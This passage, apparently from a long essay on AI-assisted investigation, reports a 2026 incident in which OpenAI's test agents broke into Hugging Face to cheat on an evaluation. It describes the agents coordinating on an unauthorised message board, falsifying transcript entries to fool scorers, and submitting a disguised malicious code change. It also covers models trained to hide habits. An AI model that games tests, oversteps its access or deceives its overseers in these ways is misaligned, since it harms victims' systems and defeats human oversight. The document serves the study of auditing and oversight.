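The agents got the custody clause wrong, and a formal proof might not have helped. If they had made the same mistake when translating the clause into formal rules, they could still have proved that every payment followed those rules. The kernel would have accepted the proof, and separated parents would still have received too little. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to compare the rules with the statute, just as someone has to read the definitions in Axiom's theorem. Comparing the rules with the statute would probably be harder, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a clause means, while mathematicians agree on what a simple group is.

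Explanations of past events are also hard to check because nobody has a kernel that rejects a report for what it omits, which was true of the flash crash as well. Before asking the analysis agents for an explanation, the minister could have staff plant a few errors, including a misread clause, in a copy of the records without telling the agents where they are. If the agents approve the altered copy too, their approval of the real records is weak evidence that those records are correct.

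## Investigating AI agents with AI after the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to try to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this, so investigators had to find out why the agents did it as well as what they did. The investigators had far more records than they could read, so, like the benefits agency, they used other AI agents to read them.

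### Hugging Face's own inquiry

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a group of related alerts revealed the intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face staff first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. To analyse the log, staff had to send these models large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the victim of an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Staff ran it on the company's own machines, so the stolen passwords in the log were not sent to another company. Hugging Face's agents rebuilt the timeline, worked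 out which passwords the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

People could have read the 17,000 events without AI. At one event a minute, one person would need about 35 working days, and a team of ten could finish in less than a week. AI's speed mattered because the intruder might still have had a way in during that time.

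When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't yet know which model had attacked it. It thought the attacker might have used an open-weight model, so GLM-5.2 could have been investigating itself. GLM-5.2 turned out not to be the attacking model.

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Grid operators keep black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid, for a similar reason.

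*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a longer timeline that Hugging Face published later, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents had scrambled much of what they sent, and GLM-5.2 helped staff decipher most of it. Deciphering is a good task for an AI model one doesn't fully trust, because a wrong decoding usually produces gibberish. Staff could also compare the agents' actions with Hugging Face's own server records.

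### How OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June one of its security tools raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking the same test but decided they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so they shut it down and made some repairs. Testing resumed two days later. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to such incidents had not grasped how significant it was that the agents were communicating with each other.

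A third alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

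The companies worked out who was responsible by comparing two sets of records they had collected separately. This did not require an AI model, because anyone can see that two passwords are the same. It was much harder to work out why hundreds of agents had joined in.

### Three investigators and 65 years of reading

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on 26 August 2026.

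The investigators had two main sources. One was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The other was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, so they amounted to a little over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write). We can estimate how long a person would need to read them all by assuming that the average transcript has two million tokens, a token is three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

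- 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens contain 2.6 billion tokens.
- That is about 1.95 billion words.
- Reading them takes 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours.
- At 2,000 hours a year, that is 65 years.

The average length is the least certain of these assumptions. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words each, those would take about 33 years to read. With an average of five million tokens, it would take more than 160 years. The assumed reading speed is also high for this text, because the agents wrote in a clipped shorthand full of names they had made up.

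Unlike Roblox's engineers, the three investigators could not practically read the logs themselves. Even if they had read for ten hours a day, they would have finished fewer than two transcripts between them. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them use its models at up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI agents could in principle read all the transcripts in under seven minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI gave them for free.

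### GPT-5.6 Sol on both sides

The investigators analysed the attack with a model that had been used in it. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and about 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model. In the largest set of transcripts, Sol's share was about 10 per cent.

The research model was unavailable for the investigation because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Sol was therefore mostly reading the work of a different model from the same developer, so the two were still likely to share errors.

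The investigators ran into the same kind of safety filter as Hugging Face did. They got past it because OpenAI let them use Sol with the filter switched off, which an outsider could not have done without OpenAI's cooperation.

A typical search went like this:

1. The investigators chose a behavior to look for, such as trying to deceive people.
2. Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed this behavior, with an explanation and a score from 1 to 5.
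3. An analysis agent read the highest-scoring entries and a random sample of the rest, sometimes sending other agents to read whole transcripts.
4. The analysis agent wrote a report for the investigators.

The investigators ran twelve searches of this kind on the full set of transcripts. Each searching agent could read only a tiny part of the material, so each report was a summary of other agents' summaries. The searching agents produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators could not keep up with those either. They had little time to read the results of their searches on joint projects and on how the agents in the transcripts formed teams.

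### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the analysis agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real. None of those agents went on to warn anyone.

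Results also depended on how Sol interpreted a question. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent.

More worryingly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behavior sound too bad, because the attacking agent had got approval from "the board". This was the message board where the agents were planning the attack, so the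 approval had come from other attackers.

A second opinion did not help here because both opinions came from Sol. The investigators caught this error because they knew what the agent had done and could judge it for themselves. They could not read most of Sol's other accounts closely enough to do the same, and they warn that their picture of the agents may be too charitable and may make them seem more impressive and better organised than they were.

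This case is close to the weak version of the argument. The investigators could give a detailed account of the attack, but Sol had selected many of the facts in it.

The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack while knowing that people did not want it to, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to cooperate again. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Sol reported a great deal that made the agents look bad, including other instances of Sol. This is some evidence against a general cover-up, but Sol could still have left out a few important things.

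### Records that the agents had falsified

Even an honest analysis agent would have had trouble with some of the transcripts, because the agents under investigation had tampered with them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries that show an agent running one command when it had really run another. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would score their test. In the cases the investigators found, they showed no sign of trying to fool people.

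These false entries were easy to recognise once someone looked for them. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". In Dwarkesh's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that the agents did not alter their chains of thought. The investigators could therefore read an agent's plan to falsify an entry and then see the entry that did not make sense.

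Sol was not very good at finding the false entries. The first search for deception missed them, and the investigators discovered them only when they followed up its results on their last visit. A new search, designed to find false entries, then missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board. The true number is therefore probably higher than 96.

All the false entries the investigators found were small tests. The investigators note that a more ambitious falsification might not be visible in a transcript, but if there had been any, they would expect to have also seen some medium-sized attempts, and they saw none.

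OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. But the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators contained false entries. OpenAI may have meant other logs, or it may have meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the investigators never saw succeed either.

### What people checked for themselves

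The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents chose most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and the investigators picked others at random. The reading was slow because a message or a line of reasoning rarely made sense without a lot of what came before it. The investigators concentrated on the most important claims and asked the analysis agents to present their evidence in a form a person could follow. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

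Some checks were much stronger because the investigators could compare the results with an outside source. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so analysis agents helped estimate the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few seconds or a few minutes. In a larger test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

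The investigators checked other results little or not at all. Near the end, they had a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort the messages by topic, but they did not have time to check exactly what information it had received about each message. The model could not reliably tell attempts to falsify transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring program, so the investigators merged the two categories.

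In *digital pantograph*, Robin Sloan makes a different objection, that people who ask a language model to read documents for them get answers to their questions but miss the new questions they would have thought of while reading. For example, nobody searched for the false entries until somebody came across one by chance. The investigators did once ask an agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found some interesting conflicts between agents.

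### How the story changed with more data

The investigators' understanding changed a great deal between visits, mainly because OpenAI gave them more records.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could say by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | They were too unsure about the data to draw confident conclusions. |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They knew roughly what kinds of messages the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how well organised they were. |
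| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They could describe the agents' joint projects, the agent that coordinated many of them, and the falsified entries. |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators suspected that they were missing a lot, and tested this by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

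For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board during the attack. When the investigators repeated their test, they could trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. Analysis agents did the tracing, but this is another task where people can easily check the answer, because the message is usually in the transcript.

The earlier gaps had led to some basic misunderstandings. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the board, and the investigators took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents.

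The new records also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hugging Face had worked from the agents' actions, which look much the same in either case. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning.

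The two explanations overlap. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 showed an interest in answers or in other agents' attempts. An analysis agent judged that the scoring was the main motive for about 60 per cent and the answers or attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these judgements in detail, and they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The findings about motive therefore depend more on Sol's reading than the findings about the number of messages or the order of events do.

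Much of the delay in this inquiry had little to do with AI. Like the SEC after the flash crash, the investigators spent much of their time finding out which records they had and requesting others. They offered to proceed with an incomplete set if they could disclose that it was incomplete. OpenAI at first accepted because it needed more time to assemble a complete set.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for permission. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, which did not include how training had led the agents to behave this way. It could also remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits, and they say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. But they admit that while editing they kept in mind that companies might not invite outsiders again after a bad experience, a problem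 that a more trustworthy AI model would not have solved.

### Whether AI's help is keeping up

In a post on X, Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for poor AI-written text. He argues that the difficulty of understanding what AI agents have done is growing faster than AI's ability to help. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but the attack was still not easy to understand.

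One reason may be the difference in feedback. An agent trying to break into a computer finds out almost at once whether a command has worked, but an agent trying to explain what a thousand others were doing gets no such signal. It can write a confident report whether its explanation is right or wrong.

Greenblatt also thinks this case was easier than future ones will be. The agents reasoned in ordinary language, which later models may not do. The agents were also not much more capable than people, and there were fewer of them than a company run by AI agents would have. The investigators had no strong reason to think Sol would try to sabotage their work.

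The report he wrote with Wijk and Cotra says that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. This does not contradict his post, because AI can be indispensable and still be falling behind. With more time, people could do the job without AI, though it would be slow and miserable. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports. By the estimate above, 65 people could read every transcript once within a year. At $100,000 each, they would cost $6.5 million, which is 16 times what the investigators spent on credits but well within OpenAI's means. Each would know only 20 transcripts, and they would then have to put the story together.

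The transcripts also will not change while people read them. At a company whose agents were still working, the 65 readers would finish the year with a good understanding of what the agents had done the summer before, but not of what they had done since.

News reports drew gloomier conclusions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly. Albergotti writes that using AI to defend against AI had a real test and "came up short". That seems too harsh for a six-day inquiry that worked out the main events, corrected an earlier explanation and found falsified records that nobody had asked about. Greenblatt thinks the investigators got the overall story and a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about some important topics.

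OpenAI's report, however, describes early experiments with an automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them. When staff tried it on some of the transcripts from the attack, it would have stopped or questioned most of the dangerous actions in each one. This suggests that AI may be much better at checking single actions as they arise than at explaining thousands of them afterwards. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran these experiments, and the reviewer had not been running during the original test.

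Greenblatt claims there is a trend, which one inquiry cannot establish. He draws on long experience of this kind of work but offers no measurement. Researchers could measure the trend by planting known events in a large set of transcripts and counting how many the analysis agents find and explain correctly. They would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, letting the agents under study improve too. People have begun to run tests with known answers on related agents that try to explain the inner workings of AI models.

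## AI agents that explain the inner workings of AI models

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents wrote, including their reasoning, but could not see what happened inside the underlying models. Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Programmers can read a compiler's source code to find out how it works. A language model instead consists of billions of numbers, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well and which nobody has ever understood.

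Researchers began by examining small parts of models by hand. One of the smallest is a neuron, which becomes more or less active depending on the text. Around 2015, researchers inspecting neurons one at a time found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. But the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 25 years of full-time work. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label them all.

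A label describes what a neuron responds to but not how the model uses it. Many researchers therefore look for circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In the best-known example, GPT-2 continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It does this mostly through attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others shift attention away from "John", and a few "name mover" heads copy the remaining name.

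Software can already find many of the components in a circuit. Working out what each one does still takes people a long time, so researchers have started giving that job to AI agents.

### How an agent studies a component

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 example prompts and one component to explain. The agent can look up which earlier words an attention head focuses on, and which next words the component's output makes more likely. It can also run activation patching, which replaces the component's output with the output it gave for a different prompt.

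Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "The capital of Italy is", but replaces one attention head's output with the output that head produced for "The capital of Germany is". If "Berlin" becomes more likely, the head was passing on which country the prompt names. If nothing changes, the head may play no part, or it may have passed on the same information both times.

The agent works in rounds:

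1. It studies the results of its last experiments.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses experiments that should tell the hypotheses apart, and writes new prompts for them if necessary.
4. Once it considers one hypothesis well supported, it stops and reports it with the evidence.

To test whether a head in the Mary and John circuit responded only to giving, the agent tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function without running more experiments.

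### Comparing the agent with human experts

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained in published papers.

| What the model has to do | Model | Components | Groups in the human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name who received the drink | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Name who received the drink | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Give a year later than 1732 for the end of a war | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
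| Complete an acronym, such as CEO | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human explanations for that circuit. The agent's explanations usually didn't match perfectly, but the agent seemed competitive with the experts. Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

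Some of the human explanations were doubtful. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The comparison would count the agent's answer as a mistake even if it was more accurate than the published one.

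Claude also knew some of the answers in advance. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and their published functions. While analysing the circuit, it had not mentioned recognising it and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Its answers were imperfect, so nobody would have suspected memorisation from the scores. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism because the published literature covers only a few simple kinds.

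To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results on this circuit with shuffled versions of them. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, so it wasn't answering from memory alone. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, which may be because it was using its memory or because it could still detect the real pattern.

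A simpler system did about as well overall. It received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one attempt, with no chance to test them. Designing experiments did not count toward the agent's score, although people would need it to design them for an unfamiliar circuit.

The main problem with checking an agent's explanation against a human one is that people can do so only for circuits that humans have already explained, where they need the agent least. Even perfect human explanations would not solve this. The agent may succeed on those circuits by remembering the published explanations, which will not help it with new ones. The published circuits also come from small models and simple tasks, because those are the ones people managed to explain.

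### Swapping heads that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the model's predictions. They swap the parts that determine where each head attends, then separately the parts that determine what it copies, and measure how much the predictions change each time. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads.

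In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score, a standard measure of this, runs from −1 to 1. If a head's average distance is *a* to the others in its group and *b* to the heads in the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.25, the score is 0.2. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits tested.

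| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Drink, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. It did worst on the boxes circuit, the largest circuit in the largest model, where even its best run scored below zero. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts', which is some evidence that the score measures something real.

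People could use this test to choose the best of several runs on a circuit that nobody has explained. But it checks only whether the heads in a group behave alike, so an agent could group all the name movers together and still describe their job wrongly. Regnault's test of thermometers had a similar limit, since instruments that agree can all be wrong. Haklay and colleagues call their method a proof of concept.

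### Models with a known answer built in

Researchers can also test agents on models they have built to contain a particular mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small models based on short programs. One calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x, so for c, x, a it should give 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Each model's program shows what each component is for, and the agent is unlikely to have read about these circuits.

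The agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five types. The best version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79 per cent right, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common type. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the overall task, with 83 per cent. Written descriptions of the components were weaker, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had trouble testing them. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests the soundest in a sample, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude, whose tests were weaker.

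Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without telling it what steps to follow. It identified the task about 77 per cent of the time, as often as their own agent. But it changed something inside the model to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In four of the 31, it never loaded the model and guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs. So even when the correct answer is known, people have to check how an agent reached its conclusion.

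Success on purpose-built models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues tested their agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions of the purpose-built circuits. Gemini often mistook components whose activity only correlated with the right answer for components that helped produce it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that the ranking from the purpose-built circuits can't be relied on.

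Other researchers plant a behaviour instead of a mechanism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have habits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

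Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. On one set of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on others they had little effect or lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent rarely used the tool, could not pick out the useful results, or failed to draw the right conclusion from them.

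### Predicting what a model will do

People can test an explanation of an ordinary model by using it to predict something they have not yet observed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma model to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named max and min. Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent suspected that the input names had misled Gemma. If so, changing them to a and b should remove the error. With the new names, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

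This check does not require trusting the agent. Karvonen and colleagues used another AI model to count the errors, but a person could recount them by reading 30 short answers. A complete investigation costs about $2.

They collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behavior, about half of them true. They then asked AI agents to judge each claim without running the experiment. Some agents had only the original conversation. Others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, the numbers that a model's components produce as it works:

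- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural language autoencoder**, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.
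- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The table shows how well the agents told true claims from false ones. The score is the chance that an agent rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
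| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the agents' instructions and settings, without success.

The tools sometimes gave the agents useful information and sometimes misled them. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called xqc. Gemma had copied that name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it actually stopped Gemma from choosing xqc. An agent without the autoencoder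 had predicted this correctly by reading the prompt.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never linked them. An edit changed the behavior in 479 cases, and the description named the cause in only three of them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports related problems with oracles, which gave vague answers and made things up when asked for detail. Some of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text.

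All three tools had done well in earlier tests on models with planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier because the training that plants a behavior leaves obvious traces. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, the word may show up in its activations even though it never appears in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake like Gemma's is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters.

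The tools could still be useful despite these results. Anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt, but the tools are meant for questions that are hard to test this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic often uses them for such questions in its safety reports. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) say that the tools may still be valuable for these questions, but that claims about causes based on them should count only as "suggestive evidence".

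Another of their experiments bears directly on premise 3, which holds that the only adequate tools for studying an AI system are the system itself or ones that share its faults. They trained a small model to predict how edits would change its own behavior, then trained another company's model on the same data about the first one. The second model predicted the first one's behavior just as well, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. Earlier work on a narrower task found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves, so the question is not settled. But if there is no such advantage, people lose little by asking a different model, and can choose one with different faults.

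### Changing the model and watching what happens

Patching experiments like the one with Italy and Germany can show that a component affects an answer, which reading activations cannot. They are less reliable for judging a whole circuit. To test a circuit, researchers usually keep it intact and replace the signals from the rest of the model. If the model still answers correctly, they conclude that the circuit produces the answers.

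Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that this also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. They altered circuits that people had already identified, without changing their size, and found that the standard test could rank a worse version above a better one. An agent that searches for the circuit with the highest score could therefore settle on the wrong one, however well it searches. Testing the score on circuits with known mechanisms, as Geng and colleagues did, is a way to detect this problem before relying on the score.

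### Checking the auditing agents

Agents that inspect AI models also need to be checked. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave an auditing agent extra material about the model it was testing. Giving the agent a codebase sometimes made it elicit less of the behavior it was looking for, and records of the model's past behavior gave no convincing benefit. Two audits of the same model can therefore differ because people gave the auditing agent different material.

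*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) describes how people use such agents to test the behaviour of AI shopping assistants, rather than their inner workings. With the agents' help, 71 auditors raised the success rate of their attempts to make an assistant misbehave from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, but they often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change.

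Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who would have to act on such reports. The professionals wanted to know which parts of the assistant's behavior the audit had covered, and to be able to reproduce each failure. They regarded the auditing agents as systems that somebody has to maintain and evaluate. A reproducible failure is useful even if the agent that found it is unreliable, because anyone can repeat the conversation and see whether the assistant fails again. If the agent reports no failures, there is no conversation to repeat, so people have to know how often it misses faults they planted to test it.

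## Whether people can relearn a system with AI's help or without it

AI agents can explain a system, but people may not understand it just from reading the explanation. Understanding comes largely from practice, which people give up when they hand the work to AI.

### A model of fading skill

In *The enrichment paradox*, three South Korean engineers try to work out how fast people lose a skill to AI and how fast they can regain it. They measure human capability, *H*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). In each step of time it changes by:

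α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

*D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, α is how fast they learn and β is how fast they forget. The first half of the formula describes learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn slowly if they know almost nothing or have little left to learn. The small number ε represents the education and training that let a complete beginner start learning. The second half describes forgetting, which increases as people delegate more.

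Suppose the benefits agency's staff start with a capability of 0.8 and give half their work to AI. The paper's usual values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01. In one step, the staff gain 0.05 × 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.004 by learning and lose 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.012 by forgetting, so their capability falls by 0.008.

If people stop using AI, *D* is 0 and they forget nothing. At a capability of 0.5 they gain about 0.013 per step, but at zero they gain only 0.0005, which is 25 times slower. The table shows how long relearning would take from zero.

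| Capability regained | Steps of practice without AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 119 |

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when other people are delegating. The engineers simulated 100 people over 200 steps. When *K* was below 0.80, people's capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. The engineers call the point of steepest decline, at about 0.85, the critical threshold *K*\*. They estimate *K* by dividing an AI model's test scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 as early as March 2023.

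The engineers describe *K*\* as a hypothesis. They have some evidence of forgetting. For example, after doctors had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel, their detection rate without it was 21 per cent lower. But nobody has observed the sudden collapse or the very slow recovery that the equations predict.

### Would a decade of delegation take centuries to undo?

The paper claims that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. Its supplement gives about 2,000 steps for going from zero to 0.5, but the equation gives 92. The larger figure seems to come from dividing 1 by the starting speed of 0.0005, which assumes that people never learn faster than they do at the start. Another calculation in the paper gives recovery times of 28 to 78 steps.

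Ten years of delegation would not necessarily reduce capability to zero. The paper does not give the length of a step in its main simulations. If a step is a year, staff who start at a capability of 0.8 and delegate everything for ten years fall to 0.59 and need about 20 years to recover. If a step is a month, they fall to 0.02 but recover in about eight years. Both delays would be serious, but far shorter than centuries.

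The model also leaves out most of the ways people learn. Medical schools, for example, turn people who have never operated on anyone into surgeons in about a decade, because experienced surgeons teach them. In the model, records, teachers and training courses matter only through ε, and raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 steps to 28. AI appears only as something that reduces how much people practice, so nobody in the model asks an AI to explain anything.

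In one respect the model may be too optimistic, because it does not allow for a system that keeps changing while people study it.

Practicing without AI before the skill is lost is a more promising remedy, though in the model people need a lot of it. With *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53.

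### What a program's documents leave out

Software is a good test of relearning, because programs are often still in use after the teams that wrote them are gone. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that recovering a full understanding of a program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible".

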